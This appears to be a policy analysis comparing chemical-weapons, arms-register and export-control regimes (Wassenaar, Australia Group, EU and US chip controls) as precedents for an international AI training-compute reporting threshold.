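| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Above 100 grams for medical, pharmaceutical or research work | Any declared facility |
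| Schedule 2, most tightly controlled | BZ, an incapacitating agent | Above 1 kilogram | Above 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | PFIB, a poisonous gas | Above 100 kilograms | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

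Governments have two strong reasons to take part. They get some assurance that their neighbours are not making chemical weapons, and their companies keep access to trade, because members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty or buy from them.

Companies needed reassurance too, because an inspector could learn how a competitor makes a valuable product. The treaty's confidentiality annex therefore allows the OPCW to ask only for the information it needs, and requires it to restrict which staff can see that information and to protect trade secrets during inspections. An AI agreement could copy most of this to protect the details of developers' clusters.

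Separate thresholds for declaration and inspection would also be useful. A plant can be large enough to declare but too small for routine inspection, which spares inspectors many visits. States could likewise ask for a short notice at 10^25 FLOP and reserve checks for runs above 10^26.

The Chemical Weapons Convention left its members to negotiate later how concentrated a listed chemical had to be in a mixture before a plant must report it. For the most toxic Schedule 2 chemicals, they did not agree on a minimum until 2009, twelve years after the treaty took effect. In the meantime they applied different limits, so two identical plants in different countries could have different reporting duties. States that signed an AI agreement before settling how to treat synthetic data would risk the same inconsistency.

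A member state that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever made such a demand, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. Syria's case shows the limits of declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but the OPCW's staff kept finding gaps and would not accept the declaration as complete. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons.

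Even so, the treaty has achieved far more than the arrangements for exercises. Inspectors visit chemical plants every year, and in 2023 the United States finished destroying the last stockpile that any member had declared. The ban helps explain this, because governments had already given up the weapons and a declaration mostly revealed ordinary industrial work. An AI declaration would reveal the activity in which the leading states are competing hardest.

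Chemical thresholds also go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. A kilogram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997, so members have been able to keep the quantities unchanged.

### The UN Register and the dispute over Taiwan

The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq had bought large quantities of arms in the years before it invaded Kuwait. Every year governments report how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they have exported and imported. Reporting is voluntary and there are no inspections. Governments reported mainly to show goodwill and to discourage another unnoticed build-up like Iraq's.

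A group of government experts reviews the Register every few years and works by consensus. In 2003 the experts lowered the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres, which brought in many more guns and mortars. In 2006 they lowered the minimum size for warships from 750 to 500 tonnes. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because rival states agreed to report more than before. Agreement may have been easier because each government could still decide whether to report at all.

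The Register has no procedure for punishing a false report, but reports can be compared because the exporter and the importer should both report the same delivery. When their figures differ, anyone can ask why, although the cause is often a difference in definitions or dates. When a developer trains a model, there is no foreign buyer to provide a second figure. A cloud provider or chip supplier could sometimes provide one, but many of the largest developers own their data centres.

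China reported to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in its first years but stopped in the late 1990s because the United States had included its arms sales to Taiwan in its own reports. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objected to its being treated like a recipient state, not to the weapons covered or the reporting thresholds. It resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States had changed its practice. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a compute agreement that asked for the location of clusters or the origin of chips could meet the same objection. Negotiators would do well to agree on how the forms refer to Taiwan before the first reports are due.

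At its peak in the early 2000s, more than 120 governments reported to the Register in a year. In recent years fewer than half of the UN's 193 members have done so. Many of the missing states trade few heavy weapons and would only have to file a "nil" report. Losing a large exporter damages the Register much more than losing twenty nil reports. The difference would be even greater for AI, because only a handful of countries have developers that could train a model at 10^26 FLOP. An agreement could exempt the rest until one of their companies came close to that scale.

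### When reporting is compulsory

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, legally requires its members to report arms transfers each year. It uses the Register's categories as a minimum, so negotiators did not have to agree on new definitions. Governments may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

Not all states have fully complied with the legal duty to report. At the treaty's 12th conference in Geneva in 2026, the European Union said that reporting remained low and called for technical help and political outreach, according to The Brussels Times. The EU supported a proposal for an informal "sounding board" where governments could discuss their difficulties in confidence. It also suggested that neighbouring countries could report at the same time to build trust.

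Simultaneous reporting could help with AI as well. If the United States and China each feared that the other would read its report and then send nothing, they could deposit their reports with a third party, which would release both on the same day. This would protect an honest government from a rival that sent nothing, but not from one that sent a false number.

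## Why do consensus arrangements stall or weaken?

A consensus arrangement can weaken when a member blocks decisions, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It can also weaken when a major state stays out, as China has, because the members then get less in return for the sales or secrecy they give up. Admitting that state is not a simple solution, because it would then have a veto too.

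### Russia's objections to new entries

Wassenaar's members keep their negotiations confidential, so outsiders depend on what officials disclose. The most direct evidence concerns quantum technology. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a review of 2023 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann and Héau write that Russia "reportedly" blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. Their source is a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of US export controls. Estevez was in a position to know, but he represented the government whose proposals had failed.

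The early evidence on chipmaking equipment was only a forecast by the Dutch trade minister. In March 2023 the Netherlands indicated that it would propose new controls on machines for making advanced chips. The minister said at the time that Wassenaar's members were unlikely to agree and that Russia might block the proposal.

The evidence on advanced chips comes mainly from the EU. A European Commission white paper from January 2024 referred to "reports" that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to The National Law Review (2026). In 2025, a research briefing for the European Parliament discussed the EU's decision to add some of the blocked technologies to its own control list. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) lists quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced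 computing chips among the additions.

SIPRI's later publications are more definite about the cause. Its summary of events in 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, attributes the failure of several additions to "a Russian veto". Nearly every EU government has a seat in the Arrangement, so European officials probably know what happened. But a government that adopts a control on its own has a reason to blame a veto, since this implies that the other members would have agreed. Some of the proposals might have failed anyway. Brockmann and Héau note that members had already discussed emerging technologies for several years, and that new entries can be partly outdated before members agree on them because the technology changes so fast.

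Russia has an obvious motive. Western sanctions already keep much of this technology from Russian buyers, but some members of the Arrangement, such as India and Türkiye, have not joined those sanctions. A common entry would commit them to require licences for the same exports. According to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis summarised in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), Russia stays in the Arrangement to maintain its status, to keep the others from turning it against Russia, and to veto proposals that could harm its interests. The other members can't expel Russia without its consent.

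A hostile member also receives the information the others exchange. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) says Russia has tended to treat Wassenaar's exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence. This would be a bigger problem for reports on AI training, which would describe the members' most valuable projects.

### Statements, chairs and new members

Russia has also used its veto on procedure. In 2023 the members of the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group failed for the second year running to agree on a public statement after their annual meetings. Brockmann and Héau found that Russia would accept very few states as chair. Several other states volunteered, but Brazil ended up chairing both groups for much of the same period. An AI reporting body would need a chair, a budget and a secretariat, and under strict consensus a member could hold up any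 of them without objecting to the threshold.

The evidence that Russia keeps out new members comes from a Montenegrin government document, which says Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time", reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a reprint of an RFE/RL article. Montenegro, a NATO member, began trying to join about ten years earlier and says it meets all the formal conditions. As an applicant, it isn't present when members discuss its case. The Russian embassy did not respond to questions. Albania's application has also stalled, and the European Commission blames "one of the participating countries" without naming it.

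The Arrangement has not admitted anyone since India in 2017, so the freeze began several years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Montenegro already follows the common lists, and its exports hardly threaten Russia. The more likely reason for its exclusion is the dispute with Russia over its NATO membership. An AI agreement would have to admit new states as their developers grew, and a member could block one over a similar dispute.

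### What the members still agree on

Unlike some states in earlier years, Russia has not vetoed every list change. In 2023 it allowed new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components, along with revised entries for sonar, optical sensors and encryption. At the December 2025 Plenary, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed the temperature sensors and underwater vision systems mentioned earlier.

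The chair's statement on that meeting lists these agreements but no failed proposals. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports that "work progressed" on updating the lists, whereas its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) reports that members had "updated and improved" them. The difference in wording could mean that members achieved less in the first year of the war, but diplomats choose such phrases for many reasons.

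The Arrangement still revises its lists every year, so it is too strong to speak of a "collapse of consensus", as The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) does in summarising an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Members can agree on cameras and parachutes, but not on the technologies at the centre of their rivalry. A compute threshold would be much closer to those technologies.

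An arrangement can also weaken when a leading member loses interest. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments, according to a June 2026 SIPRI paper. The United States had written many of the technical proposals and usually sent one of the largest delegations. If its experts don't attend, fewer proposals will be ready for a decision, whatever Russia does.

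South Korea was due to chair the next Plenary in Vienna in December 2026, which was to mark the Arrangement's 30th anniversary. By 4 December, there appeared to be no public statement of its results. In 2025, the chair dated the statement 4 December, the last day of that year's meeting.

### Which way the limits moved

The EU copies the regimes' decisions into its own list, so its 2026 update gives exact figures for the latest round. The table's first three rows are Wassenaar entries, and the last is from the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological technology. The National Law Review gives the limits above which an exporter needs a licence.

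| Item | Old limit | New limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode industrial lasers | 1 kW | 2 kW | Looser |
| Multimode industrial lasers | 2 kW, or 1 kW for the more efficient ones | 3 kW | Looser |
| Rechargeable battery cells | 350 Wh/kg | 500 Wh/kg | Looser |
| Automated DNA and RNA synthesisers | Chains of 1,500 bases | Chains of 500 bases | Stricter |

Members loosened the controls mostly on lasers of the kind that factories use for cutting and welding. Single-mode lasers with a very narrow range of frequencies still need a licence above 500 watts, probably because several of them can be combined into one powerful beam.

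The Australia Group, by contrast, tightened its export controls on synthesisers, which build genetic material one base at a time. Longer chains leave less assembly work for someone trying to make a virus. Under the old limit, a company did not need a licence to export a machine that made chains of 800 bases. It now does, regardless of how many errors the machine makes.

The Australia Group (2026) consists of 42 countries and the European Union, but not Russia or China. Russia belongs to all three of the other regimes. This could suggest, though it doesn't establish, that governments tighten controls when Russia can't stop them and only loosen them when it can.

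The comparison fits that explanation but is too weak to establish it. Lasers and batteries are large industries whose products improve every year, so their limits tend to rise whichever states are members. Wassenaar's limit for computers rose from 0.75 to 70 weighted teraflops between 2005 and 2021, before the full-scale war and while Russia was taking part. DNA synthesisers are a much smaller industry, and the machines become more dangerous as they get better and cheaper.

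Both groups have also moved in the opposite direction at times. Wassenaar added controls in 2023, while the Australia Group narrowed its control on toxic gas monitors that year by adding a minimum detection limit. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes both Russia and China, also added controls that year on equipment for producing heavy water, which some nuclear reactors use. A fair test would compare how many proposals to tighten a control succeeded in each regime before and after 2022. Only the members have those figures, because the published lists don't include failed proposals.

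### Why China is outside

In the 2000s, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to the other three regimes. SIPRI explains that the applications stalled because members still had concerns about China's record on spreading weapons technology, and that China then lost interest. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), an article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, people in China see the Arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and it has strengthened the government's drive for self-reliance in defence technology.

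China had tried following the missile regime's rules without belonging to it. In 1992 it promised the United States in writing that it would observe the regime's guidelines, and Washington lifted sanctions it had imposed over missile technology for Pakistan. In a 1994 joint statement with the United States, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, the regime's threshold. In 2000 it promised not to help other countries develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published a control list similar to the regime's.

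China therefore accepted a number that seven Western governments had chosen without it. But China and the United States each interpreted the pledges for themselves. They disagreed about how far the pledges covered components and technical help as well as complete missiles, and the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies many more times. China could similarly announce that its developers must report training above 10^26 FLOP, perhaps to a Chinese ministry. Other governments would then know the threshold but have no agreed way to settle what counted towards it.

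China has since become one of the regimes' main critics. It sponsored three UN resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, the latest in 2024, all critical of "undue" restrictions on trade. SIPRI reports that many states see these resolutions as a threat to the regimes' long-term viability. China's government takes a friendlier tone in a white paper from the end of 2025, stressing its role in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other three regimes. But since 2023 China has also used its own export controls on critical minerals to retaliate against the United States and Japan.

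### What an outside supplier does to the members' restraint

Suppose a member values keeping a machine from a dangerous buyer at *B*, and would lose a profit of *P* by refusing the sale. If there is a probability *q* that the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere, refusing is worthwhile only when

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *P*.

With *B* at 10 and *P* at 3, the member should refuse if no other supplier exists. It should also refuse if the buyer has an even chance of finding one, because the expected benefit is 5. At a probability of 80% the benefit falls to 2, which is less than the sale is worth, so the member does better to sell. The outside supplier can therefore change the members' behaviour without selling to everyone, provided it sells often enough to bring the expected benefit of refusal below *P*.

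Members can respond by raising the limit until it covers only what outsiders can't make. This may have happened with batteries. In 2023 the Chinese company CATL announced one with an energy density of up to 500 Wh/kg, the same figure that Wassenaar's members later chose as their limit. The members have not published their reasons, so the match could be a coincidence.

China, Belarus and Israel export arms but are outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Joining would not automatically close this gap, because members remain free to undercut one another. As a member, China would have the same freedom that Russia has now.

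For a reporting duty, *B* would be the value of knowing about all the important training runs in the world, *P* the burden of disclosing one's own, and *q* the share of important runs in countries that don't report. An American or European developer would bear much the same burden whether or not China joined. But without China, the developer's government would learn less and would miss the information it wanted most.

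SIPRI suggests reviewing China's three applications, although it accepts that this would be very difficult at present. If China joined Wassenaar, the United States, Russia and China could each block any change. All three already have that power in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which still makes small updates. Their interests overlap more there, since none of them wants more countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

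### The talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or can't be aimed reliably at soldiers rather than civilians. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China, so it avoids Wassenaar's membership problem, but they also decide by consensus. Their five-yearly conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control, high on the agenda.

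Governments had made their positions clear before the talks. In October the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5 for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine states that abstained. On the opening day of the talks, The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist binding rules.

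Russia first objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which kept the conference from adopting its agenda that day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports campaigns for arms treaties, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said about closed meetings.

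| When | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
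| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

The majority gave up the binding treaty first. Between about 2:00 and 3:30 on Saturday morning, it also gave up the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. The Americans also weakened the text, but the last objections came from Russia.

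Participants in UN talks on limiting autonomous weapons will keep working on a possible instrument until 2028 but have not committed to making it binding, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant step but admitted that it fell short of what the secretary-general had hoped for. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted that governments had already spent 13 years discussing these weapons.

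Before the conference, an official of Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) campaign had accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. From the American and Russian point of view, the consensus rule worked as intended because it stopped countries without such weapons from imposing limits on countries that have them. Governments with leading AI developers would want the same protection in talks on a compute threshold. A reporting duty would restrict them less than a ban, but the Geneva delegates could not agree even to start negotiating.

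### Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme

The political scientist Arild Underdal formulated the "law of the least ambitious programme" in a 1980 study of how countries manage fishing in the north-east Atlantic. Under this law, if a measure needs the agreement of all the significant parties, and they judge it only on its merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

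The law can be written as a minimum. If *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the strongest measures that each party would accept, then

agreed measure ≤ min(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ).

If 41 members would accept a measure of strength 8 and one would accept only 2, a group that decides by consensus can agree on 2 at most, even though the average is almost 8. For a reporting threshold, the weakest measure would be the highest number of operations, or no threshold at all.

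The Geneva talks fit the law closely, and they are a fair test of it because the General Assembly vote had shown which states were least willing before the bargaining began. Wassenaar's missing entries on quantum technology and chips also fit, but they are weaker evidence because outsiders infer Russia's position largely from the failure of the proposals, so they can't use that position to explain the failure.

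When a member uses its veto in an unrelated quarrel, the group can end up with less than even its most reluctant member would have accepted on the substance. This seems to have happened with Montenegro's application, which Russia does not appear to have judged on its merits. Links to other issues can also lead members to agree to more. CoCom's European members accepted stricter controls than they wanted partly because the United States could tie its military aid to their cooperation.

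Admitting China could strengthen an arrangement even if China were its least enthusiastic member, because what the existing members would accept depends on who else is bound. Suppose they would accept a reporting duty of strength 3 without China and 7 with it, while China would accept 5. China's entry would raise the strongest duty they could all agree on from 3 to 5. If the existing members' positions were fixed, adding another party could never raise that limit. Entry therefore helps only if the others care a great deal about China's participation and China wants at least a moderate agreement. China's abstention on autonomous weapons gives little indication of whether it wants one.

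The law also applies only to what the whole group adopts. SIPRI notes that Wassenaar's members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing without agreeing on common entries, and that several governments and the EU then adopted such controls themselves. Russia could keep the items off the common list, but it couldn't stop the other members from using their technical work on those items.

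## Can a smaller group of states set the number instead?

Willing states can limit exports without Russia's consent, and many have done so since 2022. The United States, Japan, Britain and the EU now control exports of much of the technology that Wassenaar's members could not agree to list. These controls are plurilateral, meaning that each government adopts a similar rule under its own law without a wider regime's approval. The method suits exports because the members make the goods, but it suits reporting less well because a group without China could require reports only from its own developers.

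### The first national controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It needed Japan and the Netherlands to do the same, because Japanese companies and the Dutch company ASML make machines that American manufacturers don't. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan adopted its controls that May and the Netherlands in June, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024).

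Each country wrote its own rule, and the rules soon differed. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to some older ASML machines, claiming authority over them because they contained American parts. Some sales then needed an American licence but not a Dutch one, until the Dutch government began requiring its own licence for those machines in September 2024.

Other European governments acted separately. Spain listed quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), while Lithuania banned exports under a list of customs codes that included aircraft engines and measuring devices. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, names seven member states with national lists and warns that the lists may differ in language, legal form and coverage.

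These differences created a loophole, because a national control applies to goods leaving the EU but not to trade within it. In the White Paper's example, a Spanish company that can't export a product from Spain sells it to a customer in a member state that doesn't have the same control, and the customer then exports it legally. EU law lets a government apply another member's list to its own exporters, but some governments lack the legal power to do so. Those that do apply another member's list don't have to announce it, so exporters had no public record of which controls applied in which country.

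### The EU's route around the veto

In a January 2024 White Paper, the European Commission proposed a common European control for items that Russia had reportedly blocked. The Commission had no general power to create such a control itself. Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, it may update the common list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. But the update has to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes. The White Paper set out the options of either passing new legislation through the Parliament and the Council or using a delegated act once the member states could confirm that they had made such commitments.

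The second option was quicker, but according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025), the governments were still discussing it in December 2024. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November.

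This depends on a generous reading of the law. A stricter reader might say that a state accepts a commitment as a member of a regime only when the regime adopts it. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission also counts promises that member states made as members of Wassenaar but that the Arrangement has not added to its list. Cyprus doesn't belong to Wassenaar. Neither the Parliament nor the Council used its right to stop the measure.

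The member states made a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026. The Commission turned these into Regulation 2026/2288, in force since 20 November.

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Member states confirm their commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts the list | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| New list takes effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

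Each round took six or seven months from commitment to law, whereas a proposal that a government submitted to Wassenaar in March 2024, and that members approved that December, reached the EU's list only in November 2025. The EU had moved the decision to a group without Russia, but it still relied on consensus, because all 27 member states had to accept the European commitments.

### The 500 series

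In the EU's list, the first digit after the letter in an entry's number shows where the entry came from. Entry 3A001 comes from Wassenaar, 3A101 from the missile regime and 3A201 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The new EU-only entries, such as 3A501 for chips, have a 5 there. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) includes 500-series entries for quantum computers, the cooling systems they need, additive manufacturing equipment, metal powders and many types of chipmaking tool.

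The second round mostly extended the controls on chips and chipmaking. It added tools for coating, inspecting and cleaning, along with a few unrelated items such as equipment for making silicon carbide fibres. The EU also loosened one of its own controls. Quantum computers stayed on the list, but a general entry no longer covers the technology for developing and producing them. The National Law Review notes that the EU's sanctions ban sales to Russia of everything on the dual-use list, so each new entry automatically extends the ban. If Russia did block these items in Vienna to protect its own supply, the EU listing still barred European sellers from selling them to Russia.

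### How the EU measures an AI chip

The EU's chip entry uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that the United States introduced for its own controls. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform per second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) tells exporters to add up all the processing units on a chip and use the bit length that gives the highest result.

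Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the main weakness of APP, which ignores operations on short numbers.

Since November 2025, exporters have needed a licence for any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The 2026 regulation adds chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if they are designed for data centres and have a performance density of at least 5.92, where

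performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm².

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and are standard in modern processors. Density makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling smaller chips, because cutting a design in half halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same.

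The addition brought Nvidia's older A100 under the 2026 rule. The chip performs 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, too low for the EU's 2025 limit. Dividing that TPP by the chip's die area of 826 mm² gives a density of about 6.04, which is high enough for the 2026 rule to cover it.

| Rule | Limit on TPP alone | Limit combined with density |
|---|---|---|
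| United States, October 2023 | 4,800 | TPP of 1,600 and density of 5.92 |
| EU, November 2025 | 6,000 | None |
| EU, November 2026 | 6,000 | TPP of 1,600 and density of 5.92, for data-centre chips |

The American rule also has lower bands for less dense data-centre chips, which the EU did not copy. The two sets of limits now overlap for most leading AI chips but still differ. For example, a processor with a TPP of 5,000 and 1,000 mm² of silicon has a density of 5, so it would exceed the main American limit but neither of the European ones.

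The EU's 2025 text contains an error that seems to come from the American original. A technical note says that a chip can reach a TPP of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which is correct, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits, which gives only 4,800. The correct figure is 375 trillion. The American rule uses the same 16-bit example for its limit of 4,800, so the European drafters probably adapted the note and missed a number. The formula is clear, but the error would be awkward for a company with a chip rated at 320 trillion at 16 bits, because the note implies that the chip reaches 6,000 when its TPP is only 5,120.

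### The same 45 nanometres, counted differently

The controls on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, show how much a counting rule can matter. Wassenaar's entry covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated as

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture describes how widely the lens gathers light and K is a constant that the drafters choose. Wassenaar's members set K at 0.35. ASML's most advanced machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet type use light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a result of about 50 nanometres, so the entry does not cover them for that reason.

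The EU's 500-series entry tightens the control by setting K at 0.25 while keeping the limit of 45 nanometres. This gives the same machine a value of about 36 nanometres, so it needs a licence if it can also align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres. States that agreed on 10^26 FLOP but let each member choose which operations to count could end up with reporting rules that differ just as much in practice.

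### Rewards for matching the list

The United States has encouraged other governments to adopt similar controls by making trade easier with those that do. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and other items, and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The exception lets a company ship these items without an individual licence to a country that the bureau has judged to have equivalent controls. The bureau decides this item by item, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not for chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the bureau exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other partners from new restrictions on chipmaking equipment produced abroad with American technology.

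The EU has a milder version in its general authorisation EU001, which lets exporters send most listed goods without individual licences to nine partner countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan.

Other governments have followed the lists for their own reasons. Norway is outside the EU but keeps its control list in line with the EU's to maintain a consistent approach across Europe, and Mondaq (2026) expects it to adopt the latest changes. Britain introduced its own controls before the EU did (Helder, *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, 2025). Its next amendments were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, eleven days after the EU's (Mr. Sanctions, *Notice to Exporters 2026/24*, 2026).

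Rewarding some countries also shows the others that they rank lower. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 partners nearly unrestricted access to AI chips and limited sales to most other countries, including some EU members. The rule would also have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, one of the few attempts to use training compute in an export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

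A licence exception works because foreign companies want American goods. A reporting agreement offers no obvious equivalent incentive. Members could offer one another easier access to chips in return for reports, but a government with its own strong chip industry would have little reason to accept.

### Proposals for a regime without Russia

With parallel lists, each government decides alone when to follow the others, and some former officials would prefer a permanent body. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new regime of close allies that make advanced technology. They argued that the existing regimes were built to stop the spread of particular weapons, and that governments also needed a way to restrict technology for broader strategic reasons or to protect human rights. In 2023 Emily Benson and Catharine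 Mouradian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also argued for a new multilateral regime.

A less ambitious idea is "Wassenaar minus one", in which the 41 members other than Russia would agree on additions among themselves without expelling it. They would keep the Arrangement for everything else, including its common lists and notices of refused exports. But the 41 include India and Türkiye, which have not joined the Western sanctions on Russia and could object to some of the same entries.

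A regime of producers could be much smaller. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could together deny a buyer most of the market for the most advanced chipmaking machines. But a small regime would have less legitimacy with importing countries, which might see it as a new CoCom. It would also need a decision rule. If its founders chose consensus, any later member that changed its policy could block decisions, as Russia is accused of doing now.

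No successor regime appears to exist yet. SIPRI found that states increasingly acted alone or through other frameworks in 2025 but made no significant effort to dismantle the existing arrangements. Governments may see little reason to risk a public break with Wassenaar when they can already get most of what they want by copying one another's lists.

### Drift and retaliation

Plurilateral controls have added new restrictions in these fields quickly, which Wassenaar could not do, but they have not produced a single list. Even after the EU's first round, the Commission published another compilation of national lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). A government that wants a control sooner than its neighbours can still adopt its own.

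Similar lists also don't guarantee similar decisions, because each government still chooses which licences to grant. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, although the chip's TPP is far above 4,800. European governments that had just agreed to control such chips could not stop this. They also don't always accept American advice about their own sales. On 30 November 2026, ten days after the latest EU list took effect, Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that the EU had told Washington not to impose on Europe its restrictions on chip sales to China.

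China has treated the controls as a hostile campaign. It opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In July 2023, ten days after the Netherlands adopted its list, China introduced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The timing alone doesn't prove retaliation, since China may have prepared the measure earlier. But the White Paper warns that the targets of export controls may threaten individual member states, which have little leverage when they negotiate alone. One reason to adopt controls at EU level is that 27 countries then share the pressure.

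The export controls restrict Chinese buyers despite China's objections because ASML, the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, can stop selling them in China without China's agreement. But if the governments that imposed the controls announced that training above 10^26 FLOP must be reported, a Chinese developer could ignore them, because only China's government can compel it to report.

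### Starting a reporting number among friends

The G7 would be one place to begin. Its members are the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU takes part in its meetings. In 2023 they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima Process. Since April 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code. The code has no compute threshold. The G7 could add one and ask every developer above it to answer the questionnaire, which would give a shared number without a treaty or a new office.

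Another starting point is the international network of government AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024 by ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. Most of the institutes can't compel companies to disclose anything, so the network is poorly placed to impose a duty to report. But its staff know how developers train and test models, and they could write a common method for counting training compute, including compute used for synthetic data and distillation. Governments could then use the method with their existing thresholds.

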